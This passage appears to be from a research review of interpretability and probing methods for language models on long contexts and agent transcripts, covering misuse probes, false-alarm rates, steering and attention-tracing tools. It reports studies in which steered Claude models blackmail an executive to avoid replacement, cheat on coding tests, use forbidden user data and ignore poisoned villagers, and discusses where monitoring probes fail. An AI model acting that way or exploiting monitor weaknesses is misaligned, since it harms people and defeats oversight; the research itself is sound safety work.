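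Taking the highest score across all tokens can work worse than reading only the last token, even on tasks where length isn't the problem. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token of a text and tested both methods. The maximum did worse in all six comparisons, and for truthfulness it lowered the AUROC by up to 0.10. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) A direction that works at the last token may have no reliable meaning in the middle of a sentence.

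Words that only look suspicious can also cause false alarms. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that a few technical terms in a harmless conversation about biology could trigger probes that emphasise the highest scores. They built on *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which averages token scores over a sliding window during training. Their probe averages the scores in every 16-token window, then averages the 8 highest of those averages. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it improved the detection rate by 35.55% relative to strong existing methods.

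He and colleagues intend this to require several pieces of evidence, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. The windows overlap, so one stray token appears in 16 of them, and all 8 of the highest could contain it. The improvement may come more from what the probe learns during training than from the rule. Their conversations about biology and chemistry averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a million tokens.

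### A lost representation or a failed read-out

When a probe fails on a long prompt, the model may no longer represent the property at the relevant tokens, or the representation may still be there and the probe's method of reading it may have failed. The Gemini results mostly support the second explanation.

The clearest evidence comes from another probe in the study, which was trained with ordinary averaging, like the one that missed 99.13% of long attacks. In testing, it instead used the highest value reached by a running average in which each new token counted for half. It missed only 1.73% of long attacks and flagged only 13.55% of long ordinary prompts, so the token scores it had learned on short prompts still separated most long attacks from ordinary ones.

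If tokens cannot attend to later ones, a request at the start of a prompt produces the same activations regardless of what follows, so those prompts test only how the probe combines its scores. Requests that come after hundreds of thousands of tokens of code are harder cases, because the code could change how the model represents them. Kramár and colleagues report one miss rate for all three positions. But if the positions were equally common, each would account for about 77 of the 231 prompts. The rolling-window probe would then have caught about 91% of the attacks at a position even if all 7 of its misses occurred there.

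The probes may have responded to the filler in the long attack prompts instead of the harmful requests. If Gemini also recalled repositories related to those requests, some of the code might itself concern hacking, and a probe that relies on the most suspicious stretch of a prompt could respond to that code. Running the probes on an ordinary request placed among the same repositories would show whether this happened, as would checking which tokens scored highest.

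A probe can fail on a long prompt even when the representation it was trained to detect is still there. To find out why it failed, a researcher should first run the same probe on only the relevant tokens, in both the short and the long prompt. If the tokens score the same in both, the problem is in how the probe combines token scores. If the scores differ, the representation may have faded or moved to another direction, or the direction may have changed meaning, as the factuality direction in Gemma did. Training a new probe on those tokens in long prompts can show whether the information is still there in some form.

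The study covers only one kind of misuse, and the long and short sets contain different requests. The fall in the rolling-window probe's miss rate from 8.58% to 3.03% therefore doesn't show that attacks become easier to detect in long prompts. But the different requests can't explain why two probes trained on short prompts gave such different results on the same long ones.

If the harmful request is one compact block of English, it is also fairly easy to distinguish from filler made of code. An agent's context might instead contain security logs and error messages that resemble an attack, or harmful intentions that emerge gradually. The rolling-window probe missed 26.25% of conversations that became malicious over several turns, three times its miss rate on short attacks.

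### Probes on agents' transcripts

Later studies have tested probes on agents, which Kramár and colleagues did not do. The results suggest that probes can distinguish many unsafe steps from safe ones, but that false alarms are a serious problem.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gave an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B tool results that contained planted instructions. Before the agent acted, probes predicted whether it would follow them. A probe that used the average activation over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed the instructions at least once. A probe that read only the last token detected two, so averaging can't fully explain the failure. A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss these cases because AUROC measures how well it ranks all examples, while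 detecting unsafe examples with few false alarms requires them to score higher than nearly all the safe ones.

Repeated checks make this harder. If the checks are independent, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check has a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm in 10 checks and a 64.2% chance in 20. The GitHub sessions described earlier averaged 45.6 tool calls. With one check per call, a session of that length would have about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per check.

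Longer text does seem to cause more false alarms in practice, even though real checks are not independent. *TRACE* (2026) tested two detectors that score a response as the model writes it. On one test set, most of both detectors' false alarms came from the longest fifth of the safe responses. Strict limits on false alarms can also make a good probe miss most of its targets. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims in agents' transcripts had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the transcripts with such claims when false alarms were limited to 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%.

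In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) inserted a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They compared the probe's scores when the model's answer was "Yes" and when it was "No", rather than combining scores across the whole transcript. The probe read only the question and answer tokens, so the model's attention had to bring forward any relevant information from the earlier steps. Such a probe may fail because the model did not retrieve what it had done, even though the evidence is still present at the earlier tokens.

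On two sets of agent tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes detected steps towards a hidden goal with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best monitors that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. This is good evidence that probes can work on agents, but it doesn't show that short training prompts are enough, because the 163,016 training transcripts included some extremely long ones. The unsafe steps also came late in their episodes by definition, after the agent had started on the hidden task, so a score that merely rose with length would have had some advantage. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for length in the training data, which should reduce this problem.

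In BashArena's longer episodes, less specific wordings of the question led to false alarms, so the researchers asked directly whether the agent had taken actions towards a hidden side task. This question suits a test in which every unsafe agent has such a task, but someone monitoring a real agent may not know what kind of misbehaviour to ask about.

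## What has been found inside models working as agents?

Researchers have had more success changing the behaviour of agents with directions in a model's activations than with components such as attention heads. In one web agent, rescaling the most promising attention heads and MLPs corrected 8.9% of the instances of a common error, while adding a single direction to the activations corrected 85%. Directions taken from one-paragraph stories have also changed how often Claude resorts to blackmail or cheats on coding tasks. But none of these experiments compared short contexts with long ones. Another study did, using hundreds of thousands of tokens of filler, but it measured only the agents' behaviour.

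### What makes agents harder to study

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, argue that the usual methods rest on assumptions that don't hold for agents. One, which they call localizability, is that a small set of components and input positions accounts for the behaviour. In the prompt about Mary and John, a researcher knows in advance that the names matter. An agent's next click may depend on the task, the page and its earlier actions together, so it is much less clear where to look.

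Stationarity means the inputs a researcher compares stay comparable. Activation patching requires two runs that differ in one controlled way, but every action an agent takes changes the page and adds to the context, so two runs that begin alike soon have little in common. An error may also begin several steps before it becomes visible.

The methods also leave out anything outside the model that affects the outcome. A web agent could perform the same computation on two days and succeed on only one of them because the website changed in between.

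Aghzal and colleagues expect existing methods to help with surface-level failures, such as a command with a missing bracket. They are more pessimistic about trajectory-level failures, where each action is well formed but the plan is wrong. Their example is an agent that goes to Wikipedia when the task asks for football statistics from espn.com.

I think these objections apply more to whole runs than to single steps. The input to each step is fixed, so a researcher can save it and patch it like any other prompt. Changes to a website help explain whether the agent completed its task, but not why the model chose a particular action from the page it was given.

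### An agent that invents page elements

To test their argument, Aghzal and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an agent on live websites, with at most ten interactions per task. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, a list of available actions and up to three previous steps. The model wrote a one-sentence thought and then an action, which it was supposed to take from the list. Over 300 episodes it produced 2,071 actions, 32.6% of which were not on the list.

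In one episode, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. It tried to type into a search box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the page had no such box. It could have clicked a link labelled "Shop" instead.

Invented elements often had names like "Search", "Explore" or "Find". To trace these names, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token. In the last seven of the model's 28 layers, the predictions for invented elements settled on such generic words. The Chinese word for "search" often appeared a few layers before the English one. For valid actions, the predictions in the same seven layers settled on words from the page. The model apparently represents a general action first and then fails to match it to anything on the page.

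Aghzal and colleagues classify this as a trajectory-level failure because the model is following a strategy that doesn't suit the website. That classification is debatable, because in a later experiment they produced the same kind of error on the first step of a task, when the prompt contained no history.

### Rescaling heads and MLPs

Earlier research on false statements by language models found that some MLPs can override information that attention heads copy from the context. Weakening those MLPs and strengthening the heads made the statements more accurate. Aghzal and colleagues tried the same changes on their agent.

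They looked for suitable components by disturbing them one at a time during valid actions, either adding noise to a head's output or multiplying an MLP's output by ten. Most components had little effect on the probability of the right token. When a disturbance did cause errors, they looked different from the model's natural errors. For example, with the MLP in layer 15 amplified, the model wrote "VAR-1" followed by a long string of zeros, which doesn't resemble a plausible name for a search box.

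Aghzal and colleagues conclude that no single component contributes much to the natural errors. Multiplying an MLP's output by ten is a weak test of this, because it pushes the model far outside its normal operation. We would expect the model to produce gibberish even if that MLP did contribute to the natural errors.

They then tried combinations, tripling the output of some heads and halving the output of some MLPs.

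| Heads strengthened | MLPs weakened | Errors fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads in layer 22 | Layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| 10 heads whose attention differed most between errors and valid actions | Layers 22–24 | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| 10 heads with the largest effect in the noise test | Layers 22–24 | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| The same 10 heads | Layers 13, 15 and 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% |

The percentages fit a set of 528 errors and 591 valid actions, so the best combination fixed 47 errors and broke 14 valid actions. It was the best of more than 40 combinations, apparently all tried on the same actions, so even this modest result may be somewhat optimistic.

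Rescaling heads works poorly here, but the behaviour may still have a circuit. To repair an error this way, a researcher has to know which step failed. For example, if the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small failed to mark the repeated name, tripling the output of the name mover heads would only make them copy the wrong name more strongly, even though they belong to a well-understood circuit.

### Which part of the prompt matters

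The researchers next took cases in which the model had written "Search" and added noise to one part of the prompt at a time. The probability of "Search" was 0.67 with noise in the task description and 0.33 with noise in the action list, so the list affects the error. But the list is presumably much longer than the task description, so noise there would have disturbed many more tokens.

Restoring the original residual stream in layer 27 then raised the probability by 0.36. Aghzal and colleagues present this as further evidence that the action list matters, but I don't think it adds much. Layer 27 is the last layer, where a change at one token can hardly affect the prediction at another, so the restored token was probably the one at which the model predicts "Search". Restoring the residual stream there would bring back the prediction regardless of which part of the prompt had caused it.

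Knowing that the list matters also doesn't explain what about the list causes the error. When a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a researcher can replace the tower with the Colosseum and see the answer change to Rome. There is no such obvious replacement for a list of page elements.

Aghzal and colleagues tried to make the model invent an element by removing the action it had chosen on the first step and running it again. This worked in only 38% of cases. In the others, the model chose a different valid action. The paired runs also diverged quickly. One step later, the model chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time, and the pages in the two runs scored 0.52 for word overlap, where 1 means they use the same words.

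This makes it hard to compare whole runs, but the 38% could still be useful. In those pairs, the first-step prompts differ by one entry in a list, which is close to what activation patching needs. The main concern is that these pairs may be unusual, since the model might invent elements mostly on pages where no other action looks promising.

### Predicting and steering the error

The results with directions were much better. The researchers trained linear probes on 1,433 actions to predict whether an action would be invented, and tested them on 356 actions from other episodes. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.80. Probes did even better on later tokens, after the model had begun to write the selector, the code that identifies a page element.

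According to Aghzal and colleagues, the early prediction suggests that the model is committed to an invented element before it starts to write. The probe could instead have learned to recognise situations where the error is likely, such as a page without a search box. At the start of the selector, the signal was also strong in the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so that probe may depend on something simple in the preceding text, such as whether the model has chosen to click or to type.

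Steering gives better evidence that these directions matter. If w contains a probe's weights and σ the standard deviation of each dimension of the activations, the steering direction is

v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

The minus sign makes v point towards valid actions, and dividing by the length of w/σ gives v a length of 1. The researchers added αv to the residual stream, with α setting the strength. The most effective direction came from layer 17 at the start of the selector. The researchers tested this direction on the original prompts, which listed the actions in JSON, and on new prompts that listed them as numbered items in markdown.

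| Strength α | JSON: errors fixed | JSON: valid actions broken | Markdown: errors fixed | Markdown: valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

Steering along the direction at a higher strength of 80 fixed none of the errors in the JSON prompts and broke 96.9% of the valid actions.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude from the drop in markdown that the direction mixes the error with the format of the list. The tasks and selectors were the same in both formats, so changing a context's content can weaken steering even if the context gets no longer. The percentages appear to come from only 41 errors in JSON and 31 in markdown, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The model also had to answer in the new format, which changed the text around the steered token. The 58.1% in markdown is still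 far more than any combination of heads and MLPs achieved, so much of what the direction captured transferred.

Steering at the end of the prompt was less effective. At a strength of 20, it fixed 36.6% of the errors and broke 1.5% of the valid actions. This still suggests that some of what determines the error is present before the model writes anything, and that the probe found more than a coincidence.

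A fixed error here only means the model chose an action from the list. It could still click an irrelevant link, so the results don't show that steering helped it complete more tasks.

An SAE was the least informative tool. Aghzal and colleagues applied one with 131,072 features to the last layer and looked at the ten features whose activity differed most between errors and valid actions. Most of the tokens these features promoted were unrelated to the invented elements. They attribute this to the SAE's training on ordinary text, which contains few examples of an agent pursuing a goal or choosing a tool. That may be right, but the search was also narrow. The best steering direction came from layer 17, whose features might have been easier to interpret.

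### Objections, and what the study did not test

Aghzal and colleagues respond to several objections, including the suggestion that existing methods would work on agents if researchers applied them more carefully. They reply that the methods give partial insights but not an explanation that anyone can act on. Their own steering result weakens this reply, because a developer could use a direction that fixes 85% of errors without knowing which components produce it. However, the developer would have to check the direction again after every change to the prompt format.

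Some researchers argue that testing an agent's behaviour is not enough, because tests show when an agent fails but not why, and can miss rare failures. A monitor inside the model might catch a failure before the agent acts. They also doubt that better training data would be sufficient, because training can have side effects that nobody looks for. For example, fine-tuning models to write insecure code made them misbehave in unrelated conversations.

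The study does not show whether mechanisms found on short prompts still operate in long contexts. It never varied context length, and each prompt contained at most three earlier steps, so history did not build up as it does in a coding session. It used a remedy from earlier research but did not test whether any known circuit operated on the agent's prompts. Its failure to find a compact mechanism is therefore not evidence that a known one had stopped working.

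The task would suit such a test because copying a selector from the list is a job for retrieval heads. A researcher could identify these heads on short prompts and check where they attend when the model invents a search box. If they attend to the "Shop" link and other parts of the model override them, the failure comes after retrieval. If they attend to nothing relevant, the earlier step that directs them has probably failed.

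### Directions from short stories that change an agent's decisions

The strongest evidence that a direction found on short text can affect an agent's decisions comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model than Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 171 emotions, they asked it to write 1,200 stories of about one paragraph in which a character experiences that emotion. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories, from the 50th token onward, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the directions in which activations varied most on emotionally neutral text, since these could reflect something other than emotion.

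They then steered the model in two agentic tests. In one, Claude manages a company's email and learns that another system will soon replace it. It also learns that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The researchers ran this test on an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognised the test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

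The other test uses coding tasks that have no honest solution. In one task, the model has to add up a list of numbers faster than Python can. The numbers in every test list increase in regular steps, so the model can pass with a formula that would give wrong sums for other lists. The researchers counted this as cheating.

The table shows the results for the blackmail scenario and the adding task. A steering strength of 0.05 means the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation in that layer.

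| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Towards "calm" or away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven such coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with equally strong steering towards it. So directions found in stories on many subjects had large effects on decisions about company emails and Python code, and these effects were what the labels would suggest.

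The labels don't fully predict how steering changes behavior. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so a scale from good to bad feelings can't explain the results. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of 0.025 and then reduced it, because at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat. Someone who measured only the blackmail rate might have concluded that strong anger made the model behave better.

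Steering towards "desperate" could also change the outcome without changing the tone. Sofroniew and colleagues describe a steered transcript from the adding task in which the model cheats but its text shows no clear sign of desperation. Reading an agent's transcript may therefore not reveal this kind of influence.

The steered transcripts were longer than the stories but probably still short for an agent. The email scenario has a system prompt, some emails, and the model's reasoning and replies, and the adding task has a short function, some tests and a few failed attempts. Judging by that, I would guess that both run to thousands of tokens, far fewer than the median context in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions.

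One example shows the same directions much deeper into a run. In a Claude Code session, the model wrote, "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient." The "desperate" direction became more active there and the "happy" direction less active, so both still responded in a way that fits their labels. But the researchers selected this passage, and they didn't steer the model there. The 501,000 tokens may also be the total used in the session, so the context itself could have been shorter.

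The "desperate" direction may have responded mainly to that sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current and upcoming text, rather than continuously tracking how a character feels. The model can track an emotion over a conversation by attending to earlier tokens. A direction that depends on nearby text should be fairly robust to a long context, since distant filler has little effect on it. Attending to earlier tokens is more vulnerable to attention dilution, and the steering experiments didn't test it.

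### Steering against signs of a test

Models sometimes recognise that a scenario is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that researchers investigated whether this recognition makes the model behave better during tests by suppressing internal representations related to it, such as an SAE feature labelled "fake or suspicious content". According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, they also used directions from pairs of short texts, for example one telling the model that the scenario that follows is fictional and one telling it that the scenario is real.

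Suppressing these representations made the model say less often that it was being tested and, in some settings, misbehave more. One scenario put the model under pressure to improve a content filter and gave it access to real user data marked "do not use". The unsteered model did not use the data, but when the "fake or suspicious content" feature was suppressed, it did so while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

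In another scenario, the model ran mining equipment and discovered that the mine was poisoning the water of nearby villages. Without steering, it noticed that the situation looked like a test and stopped. With the feature suppressed, it kept maximising production even as reports of poisoned patients came in.

These are single transcripts and could differ by chance, but Anthropic reports the same tendency across many scenarios. The trend was noisy. The steered model did not misbehave more than the older Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in any setting.

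A further experiment shows that a direction can have a large effect when used for steering without explaining much of the model's ordinary behaviour. The researchers wrote 100 prompts that tempt the model to misbehave and sampled 10 replies to each, without steering. They then checked whether the activity of four features related to evaluation awareness predicted which replies were misaligned. Among the replies that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance, and even less well when measured on the prompt alone. The features can influence the model's decisions, but most of the variation between replies must have other causes.

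The name of a feature also implies more than the evidence supports. Suppressing a "fake or suspicious content" feature may make a model less likely to suspect a test, or it may make the model less suspicious in general, including of a harmful instruction from a manager. Anthropic suggests a third possibility, that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. Each of these would lead to more misbehaviour when the feature is suppressed.

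These contexts also seem to have been short or moderate in length. In the experiment with 100 prompts, each sample was one prompt and one reply. The scenarios about user data and mining were longer because they involved tools and a second model that set up the situation, but they were probably still much shorter than a day's coding session. Steering "Yes" answers had the opposite effect after the conversation about chakras, so a vector that works in a short scenario may not push an agent in the same direction after hundreds of steps.

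### Refusals and task success with long filler

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) varied the length of agents' contexts by adding text. They used AgentHarm, a set of tasks that require several calls to simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account. Some tasks are harmful, such as spreading disinformation or committing fraud, and others are harmless versions. The researchers chose the easiest form of each task, which includes step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that failures would be more likely to come from the added text than from the task itself.

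Most tests added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of filler. The main results, which came from placing random tokens after the task, differed sharply between models.

| Model | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from about 80% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
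| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the limit of the window | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

The paper gives two different figures for Grok 4 Fast. The abstract says refusals fell from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the results section says they fell by half, which would leave them at about 40%. The fall is large either way, but its size is uncertain. The figure for DeepSeek-V3.1 is also puzzling, because the paper describes it as a comparison with 200,000 tokens of filler, which is more than the model's listed context window.

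The opposite shifts in refusals are hard to interpret as changes in safety. Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but at 200,000 tokens it also scored zero on harmless tasks, and its score on harmful tasks fell sharply. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals. It refused less often with 800,000 tokens of filler than with 200,000, although its ability to do the tasks had declined further.

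Refusal counts also don't show when the agent refused. Some refusals came after the agent had called a tool, so it might have gathered information for a harmful task before declining to finish it. These late refusals were a small share of the total, but for Grok 4 Fast that share grew with context length.

The type of filler mattered too, at least for GPT-4.1-nano. With the same number of tokens, its score on harmful tasks was highest when the filler was fiction, followed by relevant Wikipedia articles, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. This fits the distinction between length and competing items, because descriptions of other tasks compete directly with the real one, even though the prompt told the model to ignore them. Grok 4 Fast didn't show the same ranking.

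Placing the filler after the task made both models decline faster than placing it before. The number and kind of tokens were the same, so length alone can't explain the difference. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that the model has to attend across a large gap between the instructions and the point where it acts. Or a model might simply respond badly when the last thing it reads is a long stretch of random tokens. An agent's context is more like the worse arrangement, because tool output accumulates after the user's request. But tool output is far more orderly than random tokens, and the researchers didn't test code or logs as filler.

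The researchers accessed the models through their providers' interfaces, so they couldn't examine activations to see what changed inside GPT-4.1-nano when it began to refuse. They also note that some refusals may have come from the providers' safety filters. Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier work which found that ablating a single direction was enough to suppress refusals. With an open model, a researcher could find that direction on short prompts and measure it on the same tasks with increasing amounts of filler. If the direction became more active as refusals rose, and ablating it removed the new refusals, the mechanism from short prompts would still be operating. If the new refusals remained after ablation, something else would have to be causing them.

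## How can a circuit be tested on a long input?

Testing a known circuit on a long input takes much less compute than searching for a new one, because the test can focus on the few positions where the circuit should operate. A search has to consider every token, and the number of possible connections between tokens grows with the square of the input's length. Several new methods are meant to make searches on long inputs manageable, but the one used on the longest inputs (20,000 tokens) provides no causal evidence.

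### Why long inputs are expensive

An attention pattern is a table with a row and a column for every token, where each entry is the weight that the row's token gives to the column's token. For one head, the table has 400 entries at 20 tokens and 10 billion at 100,000 tokens, though about half are for later tokens, which the head can't attend to. As Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stream*, storing one full table at 100,000 tokens takes 20 GB. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers of 8 heads, so storing all 272 tables would take about 5.4 TB. The model can run without storing them because modern software computes attention in small blocks, but a researcher who wants to inspect every pattern can't avoid the storage problem as easily.

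Patching multiplies the cost. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each of 20 positions takes 2,880 runs. For a model with 1,024 heads and a context of 100,000 tokens, it takes about 102 million runs, each on 5,000 times as much text. Researchers therefore often use an approximation called attribution patching:

change in M ≈ (z* − z) · ∇M

Here M is the behaviour being measured, such as the logit difference, z is a component's output on the original prompt, and z* is its output on the other prompt. ∇M is the rate at which M changes with the component's output. This estimates the effect of every component from a few runs, though it becomes less accurate when a patch changes the activations a lot.

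Patching also needs matched pairs of prompts, which Aghzal and colleagues found hard to build for their web agent. These obstacles may help explain why, according to Rosser and colleagues, many recent studies leave contexts of more than 100 tokens to future work.

### What attribution graphs leave unexplained

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt contributed to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs from a replacement model, in which a large set of interpretable features replaces the MLPs. The largest replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. For each prompt studied, the paper therefore adds a correction for the remaining errors and holds the attention patterns fixed at their original values. The corrected model reproduces the original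 output exactly, though not necessarily by the same mechanism.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the arithmetic simple. The contribution of feature s to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on that prompt. Adding up all the contributions to t gives its total input. But the graph then takes each head's choice of tokens as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reads about "Aunt Sally" and later completes "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" without explaining why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues say that this omission makes the graphs essentially useless for many prompts. In a companion paper on Haiku, the team estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

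This gap is serious for long contexts because much of the change occurs in attention. If a name mover's attention to "Mary" fell from 0.59 to 0.03, the graph would show a weaker connection from "Mary" to the answer but not why the attention fell.

Longer prompts also make the graph much larger. About a hundred features are active at each token, so a 20-token prompt has about 2,000 active features and 2 million possible pairs. A 100,000-token prompt would have about 10 million active features and 50 trillion pairs. Ameisen and colleagues say that full graphs become harder to view as prompts grow, and that even short prompts can produce millions of connections. Their pruning typically removes nine tenths of the features while losing 20% of the explained behaviour, but the pruned graph can still have tens of thousands of connections.

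### Explaining where a head attends

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. They used SAEs to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. A head's score for a pair of tokens then becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each token:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W uⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

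Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the activity and direction of a feature at the attending token, bⱼ and uⱼ are the same for the token it attends to, and W combines the head's query and key weights. In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads matched on both names in general and names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from those heads' keys at "Sally", Haiku predicted common aunts' names instead.

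This method explains a token's attention score, but a head's attention to that token also depends on the scores of the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those scores too, but have no automatic way to find which competing tokens matter. If 100,000 tokens of filler diluted a head's attention to "Mary", the method might explain the score for "Mary" exactly as it did in the short prompt. That result would still be useful, because dilution would lower the attention weight without changing the score.

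Later tools make this kind of analysis easier. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) can explain a head's score for any pair of tokens in real time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts, and its formula for the score accounts for the distance between the two tokens. Since the weights are the same for every prompt, a researcher could compare the same parts at every prompt length.

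### Pruning the attention pattern

Stream, a method from Rosser and colleagues, searches for the highest-scoring parts of the attention pattern instead of computing all of it. For each block of reading tokens, often 32 tokens long, it divides the earlier text into k sections and splits each one in half. It scores the halves, keeps the k best, and repeats until each section is a single block. The researchers then look for the smallest k at which the model still produces the same two next tokens. Memory use grows in proportion to input length, and running time grows only slightly faster.

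Stream removed 97% to 99% of the links between tokens in reasoning traces of up to 10,000 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 90% to 96% in needle tests of up to 20,000 tokens with Gemma 3 1B. Even after a 96% cut, an attention head would have about 8 million links left at 20,000 tokens, assuming the percentage counts only links to earlier tokens.

The evidence that the remaining links explain the behaviour is limited. Matching two tokens is a weak test, although Rosser and colleagues found that when those two matched, the rest of the output usually did too. They make no causal claims and leave out the MLPs. The method can also discard relevant text, because it scores each half by its first block, and "Mary" might be in a later one. It missed more needles near the end of longer contexts, where each token has more earlier blocks but the method still keeps only k of them.

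Pruning could also hide dilution. Stream closely follows an earlier method that applies softmax after discarding tokens, so the remaining tokens share all the attention. In the earlier example with a score lead of 8, the target has a weight of 0.03 among 100,000 tokens. If pruning kept the target and 999 others, the target's weight would rise to 0.75. A circuit might therefore work in the pruned model because pruning had removed the dilution that the test was meant to detect.

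Stream is probably most useful for finding candidate routes, which a researcher can then test by patching. In one 1,000-token example, retrieval succeeded with k = 6 and failed with k = 3. Subtracting the links kept at k = 3 from those kept at k = 6 left two apparent routes from the needle to the output.

### Training a model to use fewer links

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) changed models to make their circuits easier to find. They put a gate on each link between two tokens, then trained the model to open as few gates as possible without predicting text noticeably worse. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%. Circuits that reproduced 90% of the logit difference on several tasks had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links in the sparse models than in the originals.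 On one copying prompt, the GPT-2 circuit had 9 heads instead of 61.

But these circuits belong to a changed model. On the indirect object task and another short task, only 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in the sparse and original versions of GPT-2. Draye and colleagues intended the training to reorganise the computation, so this overlap isn't a failure of their method, but it means a circuit in the sparse model can't show whether the original model's circuit still operates.

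The training texts were also short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. In a preliminary needle-in-a-haystack experiment at 8,192 tokens, a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B found the needle 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a dense version that received the same extra training. The experiment did not include a search for circuits. With about 0.4% of links open, each token would have at least 16 on average at that length, whereas GPT-2 had far fewer than one per token in its short texts. If the percentage stays constant, a longer context leaves more links per token to explain.

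### Keeping track of position

Many automatic searches add up a connection's effects over all positions before deciding whether it belongs in the circuit. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can hide a connection that helps at one position and hurts at another, and can make one with tiny effects everywhere appear important. The second error gets worse as the input gets longer. An effect of 0.01 at each of 100,000 positions adds up to 1,000, which would outrank an effect of 100 at the one position that matters.

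Their method scores each connection separately at each position. If prompts differ in length, it first divides them into spans with the same roles. For example, "war" is the subject in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14". "Black Plague" has the same role in another prompt, so the method treats the two as one position, even though "Black Plague" takes up more tokens. It adds up a connection's effects within each span and averages the totals over the prompts. A language model can choose the spans, and it does better when told which tokens most affect the answer.

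The researchers tested this in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B on three tasks with prompts of one or two sentences. The circuits were just as faithful with far fewer connections. The faithfulness measures included a strict check of whether the circuit's most likely next token matched the full model's.

Every prompt must have the same spans in the same order, so a researcher can't pool agent runs whose tool calls come in different orders. The researcher could treat everything before the final question as one span, but a span of 100,000 tokens would bring back the errors the method was designed to avoid.

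### A length test for a known circuit

Suppose researchers have found the indirect object circuit on several kinds of short prompt in a model that can read 100,000 tokens. They could place the sentence about Mary and John at the end of a longer context and vary one thing at a time.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No other names, same kind of text | 0, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of filler |
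| Competing items | 10,000 tokens, same kind of text | 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 other names |
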